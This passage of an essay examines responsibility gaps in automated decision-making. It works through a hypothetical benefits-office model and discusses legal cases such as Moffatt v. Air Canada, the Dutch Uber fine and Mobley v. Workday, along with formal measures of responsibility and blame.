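They argue that Matthias addressed only the culpability gap, and that learning machines did not create it. Large bureaucracies and companies already produced harms with no clear culprit because many people contributed to them, which is known as the problem of many hands. AI adds opacity and unpredictability to this problem.

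The gaps can also occur separately. The council can obtain a full explanation of the model from the head of the office even if nobody deserves blame for a particular error. An engineer may admit to careless work while the claimant still cannot find out why the payment stopped. Software that explains its outputs would make decisions easier to explain, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that it would be enough, since people may understand a system's behaviour only after the harm. Such software is also not always necessary for blame. A car company's manager who puts a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour is culpable for that decision.

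The active responsibility gap differs from the others because someone is responsible but fails to do what they should. An engineer who ignores a duty to prevent harm, for example, still has that duty. This gap matters because it leads to the others. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the existing concept of a responsibility gap defective because writers have defined it in so many different ways.

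### Whether the machine could be the actor

If no human is responsible, perhaps the machine itself should be held responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes the appeal of this idea for autonomous systems, which may lack the operator whom people usually hold responsible. For example, no technical obstacle prevents someone from setting up an AI that trades shares through bank accounts it controls. If the law treated that AI as a person, its victims could claim its money without first finding whoever had started it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention a similar proposal for "electronic personhood" in a 2017 European Parliament resolution, and they worry that it would distract from human fault and from prevention.

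*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) rejects the idea that a machine's decision can leave no one responsible. It argues that AI systems built to optimise have no standing under norms, so they cannot bear any responsibility. It concludes that the gap is "a mirage" and that responsibility concentrates on designers, deployers and operators. But it does not follow that a person is responsible whenever the machine is not, since neither the Mars vehicle nor the technician is responsible for the vehicle falling into the hole.

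A company cannot feel remorse, yet people can sue it, so a machine's lack of feeling does not settle whether it can be held legally liable. The more important difference is that a company has property that a court can seize and directors who can explain and change its conduct, while a benefits model has neither. If a vendor could give the model legal personality and a small bank account, the vendor could cheaply escape its own liability.

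*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small dispute about an air fare at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, came close to testing the idea. Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Another page of the website ruled out requests after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

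Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a description often wrongly attributed to the airline. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was simply part of the website, for which the airline was responsible. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

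The case counts against treating the machine as the actor, because an organisation ran the chatbot and could explain its answers, correct them and pay compensation. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and did not require it to have foreseen this particular answer, which fits the view that foreseeing the kind of error is enough. But the case is a weaker test of Matthias's argument, because Air Canada did not say what type of chatbot it used, and its own website contradicted the chatbot's answer. A company that had tested a learning system carefully might have a better defence. The ruling also carries limited weight because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision.

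### Arrangements that leave nobody to answer

Air Canada was easy to identify as the responsible party. Nguyen and colleagues explain why some arrangements leave nobody to answer by comparing the role of accountable actor to that of a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director, because the position exists only through rules that create it and assign it to someone. If an arrangement contains no one fit for the role, no one can be held accountable.

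Their 15 papers came out of a Scopus search in March 2026 that returned 472 results. Screening left 14 papers, following citations raised the number to 31, and full reading cut it to 15. The 27 interviews came from an earlier project, with 13 technical, seven legal and seven sociotechnical specialists. From this material they derived nine categories of condition, in three clusters:

- **Structural:** too many people and organisations share the work, nobody can sanction the actor in question, or the rules are unclear or unknown to those who should follow them.
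- **Technological:** nobody can understand or trace the system's output, it works or changes faster than people can oversee it, or the machine lacks the capacities that moral responsibility requires.
- **Normative:** people shift blame to others or to the machine, describe AI as inevitable or ungovernable, or put profit and speed first.

The categories divide into 20 themes, one for each diagnostic question. The category of shared work, for example, covers diffusion of responsibility within one organisation, diffusion across several, chains of AI agents that start further agents, and powerful companies that escape the rules. Two themes came only from the interviews, one of which was that practitioners did not know the standards that apply to them.

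Using three public sources, the researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in the agent OpenClaw. For instance, the software's licence disclaims liability, and no central switch can turn the agents off. They found no evidence of the other three: uncritical deference to the system, claims that it was too complex to govern, and commercial pressure.

The count of 17 means less than it seems to, because the answer to some of the questions is "no" for any current software, such as whether the system has legal personality or can learn from being punished. The airline's chatbot would fail those too, yet Moffatt obtained a judgement and damages. OpenClaw is also an extreme case, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. In the incident they studied, a person was running the agent, even though that person could not be identified for more than a week.

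They grant that the claim of impossibility holds only *while the arrangement persists*, and they place the conditions on a scale. At one end, existing measures are enough, such as naming the person in an organisation who answers for a system. In the middle, accountability needs new rules or incentives, which powerful actors may resist. At the far end, accountability is conceptually impossible because a machine cannot experience punishment. Even there, they allow that the law can hold humans liable regardless of fault or restrict the system's use.

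The study shows that a machine cannot fill the role of accountable actor and that some arrangements provide no one else to fill it, but not that people must accept such arrangements. The argument may also be circular, because if nobody at the benefits office answers for the model, accountability is impossible "within the arrangement", and appointing someone counts as changing it. The claim is still useful to the city because it implies that another audit or a clearer explanation will achieve little until somebody answers for the model.

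Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, prove an impossibility result within a mathematical model. They set four requirements for dividing responsibility among individual humans and AI agents:

- Only those who causally contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share exceeds what they were able to predict.
- At least one of them bears more than a trivial share.
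- The shares together cover the whole outcome.

No division of responsibility can meet all four conditions once humans and sufficiently autonomous AI agents influence each other in a loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure autonomy by multiplying two scores between 0 and 1, one for how far the AI acts outside what its supervisor would approve and one for how independently it forms its beliefs. The threshold for sufficient autonomy is 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of members in the loop.

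Suppose the benefits model is retrained on the caseworker's decisions, and its flags influence those decisions. With two members, the threshold is 0.5. A model that scores 0.8 and 0.7 has an autonomy of 0.56, which exceeds the threshold. The formula works as if each member could carry at most 0.44 of the responsibility, for a total of 0.88, leaving 0.12 that belongs to nobody.

The result depends on both limiting responsibility by foresight and requiring the shares to cover everything. People drop that requirement when they accept that nobody is responsible for the lost Mars vehicle, and the law drops the limit when it imposes liability without fault. The theorem also applies only to schemes that assign responsibility to individuals. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves point to joint and several liability, under which a court can hold several defendants collectively liable for a harm it cannot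 divide among them.

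## How responsibility is divided among those involved

Under joint liability, a court does not have to divide responsibility for a harm, but the city council needs to know who contributed what to decide whether to change the vendor's model, the manager's threshold or the way caseworkers check claims. In 1996, Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that make this hard: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In 2022, Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, examined how machine learning changes each barrier.

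### The four barriers

The problem of many hands starts inside the company that makes the software, where often no one person made all the decisions about a product. Separate teams write separate parts, the program relies on other companies' programs, and in a car or a medical device the fault may lie in the hardware. Machine learning adds further stages, from defining the task to monitoring the model after installation, and different people often handle each one. Developers also often start from a model that a large company trained for general use. Suppose a vendor uses such a model to read claimants' letters, and it misreads letters translated into English. The large company may be at fault for not saying what its model was unsuitable for, or the vendor for not checking. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem, so someone can still be responsible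 even when the number of people involved makes it hard to find out who.

Nissenbaum complained that the industry spoke of bugs as natural hazards that were nobody's fault. An error that was once excusable can become negligent when better testing tools appear. Calling errors nobody's fault is more plausible with machine learning, where some error is normal. Developers even distrust a model that gets everything right, because it has probably memorised its training examples. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy in tests. If it does as well in clinics, its developers can call every missed cancer an expected error, and if it does worse, they can call the shortfall a bug, even though their own careless testing may be the cause. Other errors come from a false premise, as when researchers assume that physical features can identify criminals, and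 more training will not remove them. The vendor would make the same mistake if it assumed that the caseworkers' old labels were always correct.

People can also use the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped to cause the death but intended nothing. Even people who would never blame a machine may blame its mathematics. When critics accused COMPAS of racial bias, its maker, Northpointe, replied that different definitions of fairness are incompatible and pointed to one by which COMPAS showed no bias. Similarly, a vendor that guarantees a false flag rate of at most 5 percent can treat each wrong flag within that margin as a property of the model, although people chose the margin. Developers can also blame chance, because they usually shuffle the training examples. Forde and colleagues, cited by Cooper and colleagues, found that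 the order alone could change how well a tumour-detection model performed, but somebody still decided which version to release.

Ownership without liability means that software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Some also invoke trade secrecy against outside auditors. Some blame customers for misusing a product whose instructions were unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues call this treating "the human user as scapegoat" and give the example of Tesla and the accidents involving its Autopilot driving system.

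They would make whoever is best placed to prevent a harm pay for it regardless of fault, so that victims do not bear the cost of errors nobody can trace. They also take fairness research as a sign that the barriers can weaken. Computer scientists came to expect developers to correct discriminatory models, when they could have dismissed the models as buggy or as faithful copies of biased data. This change in researchers' expectations does not show that vendors answer for their errors more often.

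### Supply chains of separate companies

The people who contribute to an automated decision increasingly work for different organisations. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, point out that software vendors used to build other firms' components into products that the vendors then controlled. Now a vendor often sends data to a component on another company's servers and receives a result. Universities, for example, have bought exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service. If such a service recognises some groups of people less well, every product that relies on it has the same fault, and the firms selling those products may notice only when something odd happens.

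A large provider hardly depends on any one of its many customers, while a small vendor may be unable to work without the provider. The provider can therefore dictate the contract, disclaim liability for whatever happens through its service, and change or withdraw the service as it likes. In the 1990s, a software company had less control over a program once the customer had the disk. Cobbe and colleagues argue that today's provider keeps control for as long as the customer uses the service, yet still avoids most of the responsibility.

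Each company also usually knows only its direct partners in the chain and perhaps their partners, a limit that Cobbe and colleagues call the "accountability horizon". Suppose the vendor rents a language model from a cloud company to read claimants' documents. The cloud company updates the model, and the system starts flagging more translated documents. The cloud company has never heard of the benefits office, the office does not know that anything changed, and the vendor can see the scores shift but cannot look inside the model. Assessing the risk requires knowing both how the model works and how the office uses it, and none of them knows both. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking the flow of data between companies, or requiring providers to find out what their customers do with a service, though checks on customers would show a provider only the next step or two in the chain.

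Their analysis is conceptual and does not estimate how common such long chains are. This is still hard to estimate, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that research on the actual dependencies between organisations is relatively underdeveloped.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the duties of the organisation using the system. In the example, the cloud company contributed most, because its update caused the extra flags. The vendor knew how the office used the scores and could have rerun its tests after the update. The office controlled the threshold and could have noticed the rise in flags. Under these criteria, actors other than the office can also be responsible, but the criteria point to different actors, so someone still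 has to weigh them against each other.

The business ethicist Kirsten Martin argued in 2019 that a firm that designs an algorithm also decides how large a part people will play in the resulting decisions, and that the firm should answer for the outcome if its design keeps them from taking responsibility. Her argument fits a vendor whose screen shows the caseworker a score and a "confirm" button but no reasons. It fits less well if the vendor supplied the reasons and the manager gave caseworkers two minutes per file. When several firms contribute to a system, it may also be unclear which of them developed it.

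### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is hard to trace upwards, it often falls on the person nearest to the accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers reported "human error", meaning the operators' error and not the designers'.

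In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane stalled and hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane. Elish also points to the certification rules, under which an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under these rules, a failed handover can only be the pilot's failure. Yet research on pilots shows that their skills and attention decline when automation does most of the flying.

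Elish does not deny that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but the Uber crash in Arizona shows how hard it is to judge how much of the blame such people deserve. Uber's software failed to recognise Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian when she walked her bicycle across a road in 2018. The Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were inactive while Uber's system was driving. A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (2019). The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

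BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that the court heard Vasquez was streaming a television programme at the time of the crash. Motor Authority reports that federal investigators named her failure to watch the road as the main cause. She therefore had some control and did not use it. The same investigators found that Uber's development decisions had contributed, and that nothing had been done about operators' tendency to grow complacent. Her case looks like what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but that idea does more to explain why she was held criminally responsible and the company was not than to excuse her.

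Operators do not always take the blame for a failure. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses when technicians quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, and the public blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found the software error. The technicians could also tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients reported pain. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden and widely reported and they could see that something was wrong. Elish selected these cases to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how often it happens. A wrongly stopped benefit is seldom reported in the news, but a caseworker whose name is on the decision can still be blamed within the office.

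### Whether human reviewers correct algorithms

How much blame a caseworker deserves depends partly on how well anyone in her position could catch the model's mistakes. Researchers have studied this most closely in courts, where judges see risk scores for defendants. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews this work. In one laboratory study, people who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. In another, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still less accurate than the algorithm's.

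In the first randomised field trial with real judicial decisions (sample size 1,891), decisions made with a pretrial risk tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of decisions made without recommendations. *Man and machine* infers that such tools are far from transforming criminal justice. The trial is weak support for such a broad conclusion because, according to Grimon and Mills (2025) in *Better Together?*, it evaluated a single judge.

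Judges do often overrule the tools. When they do, the results are mixed:

- In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to depart from the algorithm's advice in the direction of longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that some overrides added bias.
- In a study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they noticed relevant facts such as aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which says little about misconduct before trial.

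*Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely too heavily on algorithms, and in Virginia the influence of the recommendations declined over time. This counts against the worry that people reviewing a software's recommendations will simply approve them. But judges are used to deciding independently, which may not be true of a caseworker with a supervisor and a weekly quota. It also matters which recommendations people overrule. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that human monitors intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations, where they were needed most.

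The most encouraging evidence comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams could consult a score for a random set of families, which predicted on a scale from 1 to 20 whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They looked at it in at least 73 percent of those decisions. Hospital admissions for injury fell by 21 percent among these children, while the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. The workers' notes suggest that the score, which drew on the family's history, led them to look harder at what had recently changed. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores.

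The trial compared workers with and without the tool, so it measured the effect of giving workers the tool. It is less certain how much the workers improved on the tool's own performance. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because law and practice ruled out letting the algorithm decide by itself.

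The working conditions may explain much of the success. The social workers had information that the tool lacked, including the current allegation, discussed each family together, and made the decision themselves. A benefits caseworker who works alone from the same file the model scored may have little to add. It is fair to blame her for confirming an obvious mistake if the office gave her the claimant's explanation, enough time and the authority to disagree. Otherwise, more of the blame belongs to whoever designed her job.

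### Putting numbers on responsibility and blame

"More of the blame" invites the question of how much more. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure based on what would have happened if people had acted differently. An act has full responsibility for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. If other acts would have produced the outcome anyway, count the fewest other things that would have to change before this act became decisive, and call that number *k*. The act's degree of responsibility is then

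1 / (1 + *k*).

An act that did not cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *k* is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6.

In the benefits office, a payment stops only if the model flags the claim and the caseworker confirms the flag. If either step were missing, the claimant would keep the money, so the flag and the confirmation each have responsibility 1. The two figures add up to 2 because each measures how close an act came to being decisive, not its share of a fixed total.

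Suppose three reviewers vote on the claim, two votes are enough to stop payment, and all three vote to stop it. One other reviewer would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each reviewer has responsibility 1/2. With 1,001 unanimous voters under majority rule, the figure falls to 1/501. This quantifies the problem of many hands and suggests how an office could make everyone look nearly innocent by adding reviewers whose votes rarely matter.

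Blame also depends on what people believed. Chockler and Halpern define it as a person's *expected* responsibility, calculated from the probabilities the person assigned to different situations before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

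Suppose half of the model's flags fall on correct claims. The vendor knows this, but the manager, repeating the vendor's brochure, has told the caseworker that nine flags in ten are right. The harm in question is a stopped payment on a correct claim. If the vendor expects caseworkers to confirm every flag, the blame for each flag works out as follows:

- **Vendor:** 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5
- **Caseworker:** 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1

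The difference seems right, since the vendor knew about the risk and the caseworker did not. But if the vendor expects caseworkers to catch half of the wrong flags, its blame drops to 0.25. The vendor could therefore lower its own blame by trusting caseworkers' checks, even though its brochure had weakened them.

The caseworker's degree of blame also depends on whether the calculation uses what she believed or what she should have believed. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 based on what the doctor believed, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and the doctor should have checked. Similarly, if the caseworker had seen the office restore half of the payments she stopped, she should have doubted the brochure, and her blame would rise to 0.5.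 The formula works with either set of beliefs, so whoever applies it has to judge what the office could reasonably expect of her.

Dividing a compensation bill requires shares that add up to one. Shapley values, which engineers also use to explain a model's scores, provide such shares. The method comes from game theory. It considers every order in which the contributors could act, and each contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which it completes the outcome. With one flag and one confirmation, each contributor completes the outcome in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. With three reviewers, the second vote always completes the majority, and each reviewer casts it in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3.

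| How the payment stopped | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| One flag and one confirmation, both needed | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Three reviewers agree, two needed | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| One flag, then three reviewers agree, two needed | flag 1, each reviewer 1/2 | flag 1/2, each reviewer 1/6 |

Under the first row, the vendor and the office would each pay 450 dollars of a 900-dollar bill. But calling each of them "half responsible" is a misleading description of what happened, because either one could have prevented all of the harm.

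### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern say that they do not measure moral responsibility, since they leave out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them. They write that nobody disputes that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging his decision also requires looking at what else he could have done. Their measure also leaves out people's duties. A caseworker whose job is to check flags and a clerk who only forwards them would get the same figure if both acts were needed to stop the payment. So would a caseworker who risks dismissal for working slowly and a vendor that can dictate the terms of its contract, although the vendor had far more power to change the outcome.

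Every figure also depends on a causal model that somebody has to draw up. Suppose an older rule in the office's software would have stopped the same payment a day later. If the model records only that either route leads to a stopped payment, the flag has responsibility 1/2. If it also records that the flag came first and the older rule never took effect, the flag's responsibility can rise to 1. Chockler and Halpern find the same shift in a story about two people who throw rocks at a bottle, but the figure returns to 1/2 if the modeller considers it unrealistic to imagine the second rock missing. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal or typical. It brings judgements about causes closer to those people ordinarily make, but the modeller must also decide what counts as normal.

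*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2021) uses causal models more modestly, to write out what different definitions of accountability require of a system so that its designers can see which events they need to record. This makes the assumptions visible to anyone who wants to dispute them. In the benefits office, the vendor might treat the threshold of 70 as fixed, which leaves the manager who chose it out of the calculation. A claimant's lawyer would enter the threshold as a decision. If the claim scored 71 and the manager could have chosen 75, his responsibility for the stopped payment would then be 1.

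## Who must answer in law

A causal model can show how close each person came to preventing a wrongly stopped payment, but the claimant needs a legal rule to establish whom to sue. Most such rules assign responsibility by role. Under data protection law, the organisation that decides how to use someone's data must answer. Under employment law, the employer and anyone acting on its behalf must answer, and under product law, the manufacturer must. A vendor may therefore owe a claimant nothing under one law and full compensation under another.

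### When software may not decide alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts automated decisions. The idea is older than the commercial internet. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces it to a French law of 1978 under which no court could judge a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met:

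1. There is a decision about a person.
2. The decision is "based solely on automated processing".
3. It has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The benefits office clearly meets the third condition, because refusing a social benefit changes a person's legal position. The GDPR's examples of a similarly significant effect are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

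The second condition is harder to judge, because a caseworker confirms each flag before a payment stops. In 2017 the EU's data protection authorities advised that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should look at all the relevant data. Otherwise any company could avoid the rule by having an employee approve every decision. Suppose half of the flags fall on correct claims but the caseworker confirms 98 in every 100. She can hardly be reviewing them, so the decisions still count as solely automated. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence if the model is nearly always right, so a regulator would also need to know how much time and information she had.

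To apply the first condition, courts may have to determine who made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. It argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would have had little protection, since the bureau would have owed them nothing under Article 22 and the lender could not have explained how the bureau reached its score.

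The ruling does not cover every vendor. If the benefits office runs the model on its own computers, the vendor does not score anyone, and the office must answer for both the score and the stopped payment. The same is broadly true if the vendor runs the model only on the office's instructions. A vendor that compiled its own files on claimants and sold their risk scores to many cities would be much more like SCHUFA.

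Software may decide alone only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. A city office would normally need a law, because it has no contract with its claimants, and their consent means little if they could lose their income by refusing. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. Decisions that use health data, ethnicity or other specially protected data need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

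The authorities also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company breaks it by making such a decision even if nobody objects. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

### The Uber fine

The Dutch data protection authority applied the prohibition to Uber in August 2026 and fined the company €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer reviews. If the reviews stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

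The case began in France, where the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the data protection authority, the CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of 171 drivers. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so under EU rules the Dutch authority led the investigation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists two earlier fines in the same matter: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024 for sending personal data outside the EU. In the third decision, the Dutch authority found that no human had taken part in the deactivations and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

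Uber disputes much of this. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling) reports Uber's position that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. The last claim is hard to assess, because *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company as saying that it *no longer* deactivates accounts permanently by automated systems alone. That would imply that it once did, though one of the two reports may have paraphrased the company loosely.

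Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because low ratings led to the deactivation of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. That figure understates how many people the software affected, because it covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. The Dutch authority has not published its own total. It based the fine on Uber's turnover, which Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, puts at about €44.5 billion for 2025. The fine was a little under half the legal maximum of 4 percent of turnover, which would have been roughly €1.78 billion.

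In this case Uber is the actor and the Dutch authority is the forum. Uber owed the authority an account of how the deactivations worked, and it owed the drivers an account of the automated decisions. The authority found the account to the drivers inadequate. The consequence is the fine, but Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by October 2026. The courts that hear the appeal are a second forum, where the authority must defend its own reasoning.

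The duty fell on the company as a whole, so nobody had to find out which engineer had set the rating threshold. This avoids the problem of many hands, but the decision came six years after the complaint, by which time Uber had already stopped the practice. The drivers receive nothing from the fine. PersonalData.io, a digital rights group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a separate suit for compensation. The GDPR makes such suits easier than ordinary ones, because a company that has broken the regulation and caused damage must pay unless it proves that it was in no way responsible.

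### Other starting points in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but, as Rijo explains, replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026 with rules that allow significant automated decisions as long as safeguards are in place. A company in Uber's position could let software suspend a British driver if it informed the driver and offered a way to contest the decision before a human. The stricter rules still apply to decisions that use specially protected data, such as health records.

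The change matters most to people who never complain. In the EU, a company must qualify for an exception before it automates a decision, but in Britain it may automate first and correct its mistakes when someone objects. A driver who doesn't know that software closed their account, or who has since found other work, is unlikely to object.

From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulator will require businesses that use software for significant decisions, such as those on jobs, loans or housing, to notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business with a human reviewer falls outside them only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. This is close to the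 European test for token review. But the rules apply only to businesses, so a Californian city could run the benefits model without following them.

### Mobley v. Workday

Applicants can also sue the vendor under discrimination law. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a Californian vendor, and was rejected every time. He applied for one of these jobs at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it sells software and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

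In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this defence in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* US discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If a company delegates a traditional function such as rejecting applicants, whoever performs it can also be liable, whether they use people or software to do the work. The judge distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software was the second kind.

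The judge tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers know nothing about it. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover agents, the vendor would not be liable either, and nobody would be. Since the vendor in the example is obviously at fault, this responsibility gap comes entirely from legal definitions. The judge closed it by reading the word "agent" as Congress had written it.

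The ruling was narrower than some headlines suggested. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate. She let Mobley proceed with the claim of "disparate impact", meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group regardless of intent.

In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action that people over 40 could choose to join. Workday objected that employers use its tools in different ways and that applicants have different qualifications. Lin answered in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that the applicants shared one central question: whether the recommendation system disadvantages older applicants. The standard of proof at this step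 is low, and the decision meant only that other applicants would be notified of the case. The scale could be very large. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites court filings that say employers using the software rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period.

The plaintiffs later added claims under California's anti-discrimination law. Lin at first found that they had not connected these claims to California, but on 22 June 2026 she let an amended version go ahead. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin held a vendor acting as an agent directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Applicants from other states can also rely on the law because they allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California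 headquarters. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the software detects illness indirectly, for instance through medical leave. She threw out a race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory based on Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

### Who holds the evidence

A plaintiff who may sue the vendor still has to prove the discrimination, and two rulings issued by another judge in the case on 29 May 2026 made that harder. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that Workday may keep the results of its bias tests secret. The tests were privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday tells the public that it rigorously tests its products, but the judge held that merely mentioning the tests outside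 court did not waive the privilege. In New York City, by contrast, employers must publish a summary of a bias audit before they use certain hiring tools.

The judge also found that Workday did not have to produce its customers' data about applicants because it did not control that data. Some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Workday and its customers could thus refer the applicants to each other, and the judge could only encourage everyone to work out the problem. The plaintiffs obtained Workday's workforce diversity reports because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring and the reports may show what it knew about disparities.

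On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data did not include it, and gave no opinion on causes.

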